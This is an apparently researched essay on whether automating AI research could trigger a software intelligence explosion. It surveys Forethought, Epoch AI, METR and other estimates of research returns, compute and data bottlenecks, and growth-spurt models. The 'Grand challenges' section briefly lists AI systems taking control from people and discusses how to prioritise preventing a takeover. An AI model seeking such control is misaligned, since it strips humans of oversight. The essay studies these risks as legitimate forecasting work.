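Their first reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest do not determine it. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance enough to make up for no progress in medicine or particle physics. This may meet their definition of a century of progress, but it would not be what most people imagine by the phrase. They also concede in a footnote that the fastest fields may shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and so count for less in the average.

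Forethought also expects abundant AI thinking to allow better use of scarce equipment. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of researchers' time on choosing the best ones and analyzing the results. AI could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, while the high value of experiments would attract people and money to run more of them. Finally, developers could train AI specifically for science, which human brains did not evolve to do, and one system could be an expert in many fields at once.

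To put a number on the equipment problem, the authors split research effort into thinking ($C$) and physical inputs ($P$):

$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

The 0.7 comes from the share of US research spending that goes on labor. The table below uses this formula and the paper's other values ($\lambda = 3/4$ and $\beta = 2.4$), with effort rising smoothly over ten years:

| Growth in AI research effort | Progress if only thinking matters | Progress if equipment does not grow |
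|---|---|---|
| 10,000x (no new chips) | 125 years | 70 years |
| 10 million x (conservative) | 280 years | 170 years |
| 100 trillion x (aggressive) | 660 years | 430 years |

Both of the paper's scenarios still bring more than a century of progress in a decade. With no new chips, the decade would bring 70 years of progress, which would still be extraordinary. The paper says a 10,000-fold increase would be enough even with limited equipment, but that is too optimistic if equipment does not grow at all.

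The formula also makes an optimistic assumption about how far thinking can replace equipment. It implies that a laboratory with a tenth of the equipment could keep up by doing 2.7 times as much thinking, and that each further tenfold cut would require only another 2.7-fold increase. That is plausible for a chemist who wastes many experiments, but much less so for a physicist who needs an accelerator. If thinking and equipment are strict complements, extra thinking without more equipment eventually adds nothing. Data on current spending cannot settle this, because no laboratory has ever had ten thousand times more thinking than equipment.

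Waiting is a separate problem because the ideas equation doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which growth rises only with the logarithm of effort. In the conservative scenario, technology would grow by 19.6 percent a year at the end of the decade, above the 15 percent that counts as ten times the normal rate. They admit that their case "no longer seems clear" under this version, even though it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The average rate over the decade matters more than the final rate, and it would be about 10.6 percent a year, enough for roughly 70 years of progress at the normal rate.

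The footnote credits this point to the economist Phil Trammell, who has since developed it further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026). He gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and that better tools for dividing up and combining work raise that limit.

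In Trammell's model, the usual forecasts hold if the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers. If it rises more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation speeds up progress once but doesn't keep accelerating it. A century of progress in a decade could still happen then, but only if the one-time increase were about tenfold. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that past growth rates cannot show when it will happen, because researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to find the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

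*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that if 90 percent of scientific work is routine and the other 10 percent is a chain of insights that each depend on the last, speeding up only the routine part can make science at most ten times faster. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration. Adding AI researchers would not speed up the chain of insights, but faster ones could, at least where thinking causes the delay.

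The case for a large acceleration after parity is therefore much stronger than the case for a century of progress in a decade. A large acceleration requires only that AI can do most research thinking and that its numbers grow moderately. Achieving the century of progress also requires either far more chips or equipment that keeps up, and fields that can use millions of extra researchers at once.

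### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly interested in what a technology explosion would do to society. They use "grand challenges" for developments that could greatly change how well the future goes, and worry that these would arrive faster than people and institutions could respond. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Their list includes AI systems taking control from people, new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones, and a small group seizing power with an automated army. It also covers governments that use AI to make their rule permanent, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and extremely persuasive AI. Some of the challenges are opportunities, such as sharing great wealth widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all of this to a future superintelligence, because some problems would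 arrive before it and some solutions, such as treaties, take years to negotiate. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an AI takeover would make the other challenges irrelevant, so preventing one should come first. Moorhouse replied that priorities should also depend on how likely a takeover is and how much people can do about it, and that a risk that could ruin everything does not automatically deserve all the effort.

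## When AI research done by AI would keep speeding up

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research done by AI keeps speeding up in their aggressive scenario but not in their conservative one. Which assumption is right depends on whether the AI doing the research would improve faster than the remaining problems got harder.

### The feedback loop

If an AI company handed all of its research to AI and could not get more chips, its AI researchers could still improve the software, which includes the algorithms, the training data and the tools that a model uses. If they found a way to run each AI researcher on half as much computing power, the company could run twice as many on the same chips. If they found a more efficient way to train models, the company could train a more capable model on the same chips, and each AI researcher would do better work. In both cases research effort would grow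 without new hires or more chips, and the extra effort would go into finding the next improvement.

Older technologies have similar loops. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the programs that engineers use to design better chips. But a faster design program speeds up only part of an engineer's work. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI software speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

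Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought paper of March 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared this growth in research effort with the growing difficulty of research. It used a single number, $r$, for the returns to research effort. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines $r$ as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research work done so far. Software "doubles" when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers. If doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as good, that is two doublings, and $r$ is 2. If it makes software only about 1.4 times as good, that is half a doubling, and $r$ is 0.5.

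An $r$ above 1 means that fully automated research speeds up. Each time software doubles, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. But the software is now twice as good, so the AI researchers also do twice as much work each month. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in the workforce gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before:

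$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

Each doubling is shorter than the last if $r$ is above 1, which makes the exponent negative, and longer if $r$ is below 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
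|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 3 weeks | 2 years and 2 months |

This calculation assumes that twice as much effort produces results twice as fast, so $\lambda$ in the ideas equation is 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is lower and the exponent becomes $\lambda(1/r - 1)$. Progress then speeds up or slows down more gradually, but which of the two happens doesn't change. With $r$ at 1.5 and $\lambda$ at 1/2, for example, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.79 times.

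### Why the doublings would not go on forever

With $r$ at 1.5, the first three doublings take about 14.5 months, and each later set of three takes half as long as the set before it. The total never exceeds about 29 months, however many doublings there are, so the equation predicts infinitely good software by then.

Like the Type II explosion in growth economics, this cannot literally happen. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation could still describe progress well for a while, and that software could improve enormously in that time.

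One limit is how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden point out that no program will ever make a basic calculator think as well as a top human expert. As software approaches its limit, $r$ has to fall below 1. Another limit is what Ord calls the generation time, the time AI takes to build better AI and put it to work. Software can become infinitely good in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a week, there could be no more than about 126 generations in 29 months.

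Ord also shows that progress can keep speeding up without becoming infinite at a fixed date. In the equation with $r$ above 1, each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by the same factor. If each doubling instead added the same amount to the growth rate, growth would still be faster than exponential, but software would stay finite at every date. Ord therefore considers the most explosive outcome less likely than the standard equation implies.

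### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, $r$ is about 2. This method works only if both have grown steadily for some time, and few fields have good records of either.

Chess is an exception. The 2024 survey *Estimating Idea Production* used data from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve and test in public. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the researchers converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have brought the same gain, and measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran. They estimated $r$ at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be slightly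 above 1. But tests use computing power as well as developers' ideas, and an AI company with a fixed stock of chips could increase only the ideas.

The survey also covered computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate of $r$ was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant. The researchers had only an average rate of improvement for each field, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. Epoch AI gave more weight to the chess result because the data were better, and it did not think the evidence for a software explosion was strong. But all these estimates are far above the 0.25 that Epoch AI found for the US economy as a whole.

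Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range is entirely above 1. According to a machine-written summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, in another of their calculations a shortage of computing power cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1, and they want experiments to test such assumptions directly, for example by giving research teams random computing budgets.

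Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. The averages across the three subfields were 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, so each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The 17-month estimate depends heavily on $\lambda$. A value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect less than a doubling. With the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if $\lambda$ were 1 and about 44 months if it were 1/2. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so they leave out any jump in speed when AI first takes over the research.

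Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates of $r$ may not measure the right things. Most are based on training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run once trained. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort. If the number of authors in computer vision doubled every four years, but the wider group whose work the field relied on doubled every two, the true $r$ would be half the estimate. Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, and Ord adds that models based on efficiency leave out the option of making AI smarter as well as cheaper.

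### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Even if $r$ is above 1, progress may not speed up by much before software reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimated how large and fast a software intelligence explosion would be. They began with AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers thinking 30 times as fast. They assumed that computing power stayed fixed from then on, and that people never paused the work to check its safety.

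Davidson and Houlden's results depend mainly on three numbers. The first is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software progress becomes when this AI takes over. Their evidence included guesses from five AI researchers that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and a simple economic model that gave 15 times for software alone. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times for software, with a middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

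Their second number is $r$, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a middle value of 1.2. They started from an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
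| Researchers no longer get larger computers that make new algorithms possible | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

The evidence for some of these adjustments is thin, and a different judgment on one of them can reverse the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, because they think a more capable AI researcher is worth more than an extra one. If they counted it as one, the same steps would give an $r$ of about 0.6, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

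The third number is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns over a lifetime with about $10^{24}$ calculations, and suppose that training the first AI to automate AI research would take about $10^{28}$. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement. They think better training data and learning methods could go much further, and estimate a total improvement of 6 to 16 factors of ten, though they admit this involves a fair amount of guesswork. At the recent pace, each factor of ten is about a year of AI progress.

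The simulation picks a random value for each number from its range, and another for how much researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. It then calculates how long each successive doubling of software takes, using an equation like the one above. After each doubling it lowers $r$ slightly, so that $r$ reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Progress can therefore speed up for a while before slowing down.

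Davidson and Houlden put the chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60 percent, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20 percent. They put the chance of three years' progress in four months at about 40 percent. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and about three more to reach o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The estimates count only progress from software, but they measure it against past overall progress, half of which came from software and half from more computing power. Three years of overall progress therefore means six years of software progress at the past pace.

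With the middle value for every input, nearly all of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. Software progress starts at 8 times its old pace, rises to a little over 9 times after about three months, and falls back below 8 times within six months. The first year brings about 6.5 years' worth of software progress, or just over three years' worth of AI progress overall. For progress to speed up much further, $r$ would have to start well above 1.2 and software would have to have a lot of room to improve.

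Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and place little faith in the exact probabilities. They are more confident that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and possibly more than ten times. They do not expect it to be thirty times as fast without a completely new approach to AI. Two other versions of the model, one that allows time for retraining and one in which automation arrives gradually, gave similar results.

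### A condition for partly automated research

The condition that $r$ must be above 1 applies when AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a more general condition that also works while people still do some of it. They multiply three elasticities:

$$\begin{gathered}
\text{return to research} \\
\times\ \text{response of research effort to AI capability} \\
\times\ \text{response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency} \\
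> 1
\end{gathered}$$

The return to research is the same as $r$, except that effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. The other two elasticities describe how an improvement in algorithms feeds back into research by making AI more capable. If the product of all three is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Under full automation, doubling software efficiency is usually assumed to double research effort. The last two elasticities then multiply to 1, so the condition becomes $r$ above 1. Before full automation, a 1 percent improvement in efficiency might add only 0.6 percent to research effort, because the human researchers do not improve with the software. An $r$ of 1.5 would then be too low, because 1.5 times 0.6 is 0.9, but an $r$ of 2 would be enough. Self-sustaining acceleration could therefore begin before AI does all the research.

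Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how close AI research is to this threshold. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, that gain must also double research effort for progress to keep speeding up, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

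The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic said that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. If AI only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point. Research as a whole also speeds up less than engineering does, because experiments need computing power too.

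But the 9 percent is an average, and the figure for recent models could be much higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last six points, the gain would be about 26 percent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their estimate also predates METR's finding in November that AI was nearly doubling the pace of improvement at Anthropic, though a single doubling does not show that progress will keep speeding up.

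The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. If the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, slightly below the estimated gain. If the return were 0.7, the threshold would be about 22 percent. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress did not speed up to match, the return to research would be lower than 1 and the threshold would be higher.

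The calibration is therefore consistent with AI research having already passed the threshold. Two of the researchers, writing for METR, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept the conclusion that AI had not yet reached the threshold, but think the newest systems are probably getting close.

Even if AI research passes the threshold, it might speed up only temporarily, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two steps that each account for half of the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step almost free would double overall efficiency, but further work on it would achieve almost nothing. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. AI may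 be best at this kind of work because it can quickly check whether a change has helped, whereas testing a new design for a whole model is much more expensive.

### Loops through hardware and the economy

AI could also speed up its own progress by helping people design better chips or by earning the money to buy more of them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modeled such feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They found that progress can keep speeding up even when no single loop is strong enough to sustain the acceleration alone.

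For example, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research on that technology by 0.6 percent and research on the other by 0.5 percent (these numbers are invented). If software improves by 1 percent and hardware doesn't improve, software research speeds up by only 0.6 percent, and progress slows in percentage terms. If both improve by 1 percent, both kinds of research speed up by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. The general model puts all of these effects into a table of numbers called a matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, 1.1 in this example, measures the combined strength of the loops, and progress keeps speeding up if it is above 1.

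Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, automating software and hardware research quickly enough could cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same theory to the economy. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data. AI companies can use these to train better models, run more experiments or run more AI researchers. In their equation, the strengths of these economic loops add to the strength of the software loop, and progress keeps speeding up if the total is above 1. Their estimate of a 9 percent gain per point implies a strength of about 0.56 for the software loop, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.44.

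No one knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues say a version of the loop is clearly already operating within AI companies, which use growing revenue to buy more chips. But outside investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so revenue from better models does not directly determine how many chips they can buy. The loop is even harder to measure in the wider economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years.

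Even if $r$ for software is below 1, feedback loops through hardware and the economy could keep AI progress speeding up over many years. They are less likely to compress years of progress into months, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

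## What could stall the software feedback loop

The condition that $r$ must be above 1 accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but AI researchers would also need computing power for experiments, time to train new models, data for those models to learn from, and enough skill to do every part of the job. A shortage of any one of these could slow or stop the loop.

### Computing power for experiments

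AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new algorithm will work. They have to train a model with it, which takes computing power, and the stock of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 R&D computing power for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

How much a shortage of chips would matter depends on whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If computing power gets 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2 percent more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If researchers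 and computing power are complements, there is a limit to how fast research can go on a fixed stock of chips, no matter how many researchers are added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would keep speeding up once AI can fully replace human researchers. If the inputs are substitutes, $r$ only has to be above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and thinking makes up half of research effort, $r$ has to be above 2. If the inputs are complements, each discovery has to make the next one easier to find. If that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

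To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's computing power per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. They then repeated the calculation, counting experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw computing power, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

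The same history can give opposite answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose computing power halves in price relative to wages, and a company responds by using four times as much of it per researcher, which is an elasticity of 2. But suppose the company's largest models also take eight times as much computing power to train as before. A full-size experiment now costs four times as much relative to wages, and the company runs half as many per researcher, which is an elasticity of 0.5. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

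The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide computing power, from a news report that OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were right, the answer should not have changed when they allowed for the size of the largest models.

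In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied to the objection that limited compute would hold back software progress. Sceptics had pointed to US manufacturing, where economists put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at about 0.7. Davidson calculates that a similar figure for AI research would limit software progress on today's chips to about six times its current speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Elasticity estimates from across the economy imply limits of between 2 and about 100 times the current speed.

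Davidson finds a top speed below 10 implausible. Abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every part of the code, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to save on equipment. The economic estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply it many thousands of times. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making everyone at a company as good as its best researcher would speed up AI progress sixfold.

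Davidson also argues that the number of experiments would rise, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. This does not help if only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, because the largest models grow more powerful at the same rate. But algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's capacity for such experiments shrank, as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because total computing power was still growing quickly.

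A harder problem for Davidson is that some algorithms only help in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones, which is less than half the growth rate. Forethought accepted in September 2026 that holding computing power fixed might halve $r$ for this reason, which could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would put all of them below 1, though Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 already includes a cut of about this size. But researchers may have found mostly large-scale algorithms because they expected ever larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small models.

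Davidson's best guess in 2025 was a top speed of at least 30 times. With a top speed of 30, a thousand times as much thinking would make software progress about 10 times as fast, compared with about 32 times without a top speed. The acceleration would be much smaller, but still large. Forethought gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would have the same effect within a year as multiplying training compute by 100,000.

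### Time to train new models

Many new algorithms help only once a company has trained a new model with them, which can take three months or more. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson treats each generation of AI as two steps, improving the software and then training the model. For progress to go twice as fast, both steps have to take half as long.

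By his central estimate, software has to double about five times before AI researchers can improve it twice as fast. Retraining adds one more doubling, which lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computing power, and so in half the time. Progress therefore doubles in speed after six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

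The 20 percent figure assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 but training still takes 30 or 100 days. The table shows how long software takes to become infinitely good in the simulation. Real software would reach its limits before then.

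| Doublings of software needed to double its pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but progress still speeds up. A company could also avoid some of the delay by improving a model it already has, such as by training it further on particular skills, connecting it to better tools or finding a cheaper way to run it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such improvements, or cheaper training, can go, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much slow processes hold AI research back.

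### Data and quick feedback

Language models learned much of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues say the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have found a partial replacement, which is to let a model make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones a computer can confirm are right.

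Trial and error works best when each attempt is quick to make and check. According to the news outlet Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, because software can play games at enormous speed. Nobody can practice driving on real roads that fast. A teenager needs about 20 hours to learn, and Waymo's driverless cars needed vastly more. Much of AI research is closer to chess, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. But there is no quick test of whether a research direction deserves a year's work, and little data on how skilled researchers decide. Davidson thinks a lack of such data could delay the full automation of AI research.

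Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data will matter less once AI has automated the research. It argues that the loop does not need ever more data, because better software means getting the same ability from less of it. Researchers can also reuse the same data in each experiment.

However, data quality would get harder to improve. Companies now get good training examples from human experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer.

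AI would also have trouble learning its own inventions. It learned today's methods from millions of articles, tutorials and pieces of code, but nobody will have written that much about a method AI has just discovered. A few AI-written papers would not be enough, because language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever reads or hears. Davidson calls this added difficulty a "paradigm tax".

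Davidson thinks data problems would slow every stage by about the same proportion. If two successive stages would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and six weeks, and the later stage would still be faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. But the slowdown might not stay proportional, because $r$ would fall if each generation needed more expensive examples than the last. Existing estimates of $r$ may also be too high, as Davidson acknowledges, because some past progress that researchers attribute to algorithms may have come from better human data.

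### Easy gains and hard ones

AI can speed up research without being equally good at every part of it, but the parts it does badly may limit how long the speed-up lasts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. A robot picks faster and more cheaply than a person but can reach only the low apples, while the person can reach all of them.

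Suppose a tree has 40 low apples and 60 high ones. A robot picks all 40 low apples. A person also picks 40, but takes them evenly from the whole tree, leaving 24 low and 36 high. The harvests are equal, but the robot can do nothing more with its tree, whereas the person can carry on. In symbols, if $h$ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

$$\text{share remaining} = h\,e^{-(p_H x_H + p_A x_A)} + (1-h)\,e^{-p_H x_H}$$

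Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and on AI agents, and $p_H$ and $p_A$ are how fast each finds apples. Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term, so without human effort the share of apples remaining never falls below $1-h$. The cheapest plan is to use agents until their returns drop to human returns, then pay people. A new generation of agents with a longer reach brings another burst of gains, followed by another slowdown.

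An agent's contribution is hard to express as a number of researchers. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in "about 1 week", though elsewhere they put it at around a month. In either case, running the agent twice would not give twice the progress, because the first run would already have made the easy gains.

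Their best example of the pattern is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21 percent by itself, and companies have since used it in much larger models. Two of the improvements made with AI used standard programming techniques and saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because Muon came early, when larger gains were still available. In one counterexample, an AI system beat the best human version of a program used in AlphaFold by more than 15 percent. Experts thought its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed.

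METR (2026) used the same contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget above which people are better value than agents. It estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The agents' results come from a single run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* points out that METR tested only AI working alone, whereas researchers normally work with it.

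Low returns from today's agents would not prevent a software intelligence explosion if each generation's improvements were enough to build a successor that could find much harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty say this depends on how many undiscovered improvements are fairly simple and how many need deep new ideas. The NanoGPT results show where agents stopped in the first half of 2026, but not how much the next generation would find just beyond that point.

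### A temporary growth spurt

Acceleration could also stop because AI was improving only part of the process, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Suppose training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add together. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

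In this example, the two processes initially use 90 and 10 units of resources, and AI improves only the larger one. Halving that process's resource use takes six months at first. The example also assumes that AI works faster in proportion to overall efficiency, so if training needs half the resources, the next halving takes half as long. It leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Halving | Cost of the process AI improves | Cost of the other process | Total cost | Time taken | Growth in overall efficiency per month |
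|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 6 months | 10% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 3.3 months | 17% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 2 months | 24% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10 | 15.6 | 1.3 months | 27% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 | 0.9 months | 24% |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10 | 11.4 | 0.8 months | 16% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 10 | 10.7 | 0.7 months | 10% |

For almost a year, progress looks like the beginning of an intelligence explosion. It then slows, and 15 months in it is back at its starting pace, even though AI is halving the cost of its own process faster than ever. By then training is about nine times cheaper, which would have taken 22 months at the original pace. It can never become more than ten times cheaper unless someone improves the other process.

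Early acceleration is therefore poor evidence of how far the acceleration will go. Someone with data from only the first four rows would estimate a strong feedback loop and predict an explosion. If AI later learned to improve the neglected process, progress could accelerate again.

### Narrow and broad capability

Algorithms could also keep improving faster and faster while AI's broader, more valuable abilities lag behind. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on whether each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds as much to those abilities as the last one did.

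Suppose three successive doublings take 4 months, 3 months and 2.25 months, so algorithms are improving faster and faster. If the doublings make AI 4 percent, 2 percent and 1 percent more useful in the wider economy, usefulness grows by 1 percent a month at first but by only about 0.4 percent a month by the third doubling. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 4 percent to 3.6 and then 3.2, usefulness speeds up along with the algorithms. (These numbers are invented.)

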